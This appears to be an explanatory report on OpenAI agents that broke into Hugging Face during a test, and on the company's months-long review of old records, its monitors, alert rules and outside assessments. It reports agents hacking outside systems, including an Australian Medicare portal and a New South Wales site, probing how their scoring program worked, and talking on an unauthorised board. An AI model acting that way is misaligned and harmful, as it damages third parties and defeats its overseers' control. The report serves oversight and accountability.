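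The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the program that scored them worked, and that many were already confident their own task was impossible. Hiding the solutions better would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but not the agents' interest in the scoring program. The account from Wijk and colleagues, who were outside investigators, seems better supported because they traced the agents' reasoning and messages through the attack, though analysis agents chose most of the passages they read.

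According to both reports, impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI also searched millions of earlier runs and found that the problem had been developing during training. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant. But more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, rose sharply, so counting incidents alone would not have revealed the change. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight had made its searches better at recognising this behaviour.

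In another retrospective check, OpenAI applied the reviewing model it offers to Codex users to some of the runs. OpenAI says the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI gave no false positive rate.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the work. Under that rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would probably have been a reason to stop the test.

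### Searching months of old records

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a wider review of what its agents had done in earlier months. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data, that OpenAI expected it to take months, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. The Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case OpenAI has found.

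The review costs more than $500,000 a day (Kitson, 2026, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*). That is more than the cost of all the model credits the outside investigators used.

The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that a person would need 66 million years to read the 50 petabytes. That is about right if every byte is ordinary English text. But much of it may be repeated history, so there is probably far less distinct material.

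OpenAI can't be examining most of this data as closely as the outside investigators examined their transcripts. The investigators' 6.5 billion tokens take up about 26 gigabytes, so their $400,000 in credits comes to about $15,000 per gigabyte. If its review lasted 100 days at $500,000 a day, OpenAI would spend about $1 per gigabyte, or about $100 per gigabyte of unique data if 99% were repeats.

At that price, OpenAI has to search for particular signs and closely examine only what it finds. The News International lists several, including unauthorised access to websites, changes to websites, actions involving passwords, and use of sensitive credentials. These searches are better suited to finding break-ins than misuse of permitted access.

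The review has found incidents long after they happened. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on 18 June, the agent compiling figures on medical spending got into the Australian Medicare portal. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* adds that the agent obtained public and non-public data. OpenAI apparently learned of this only in August, at least six weeks later, and the public heard about it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in late September.

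In a second Australian case, agents entered a New South Wales government website in June and saw non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The Guardian attributed the delay to the volume of data. The attack on Hugging Face was discovered within about a week because an alert went off and the victim had also noticed. When there is no alert and the victim doesn't notice, the delay depends on how soon someone searches the records from the month of the incident.

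Such delays also affect how long companies need to keep transcripts. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 90 days, even a record from 30 June would have been gone by 28 September, the day before it found the New South Wales access.

Outside researchers may be able to start sooner next time. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot includes a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. Wijk and colleagues did not obtain the complete set of transcripts until their third visit, but assessors who already know how OpenAI stores them could ask for the full set on the first day.
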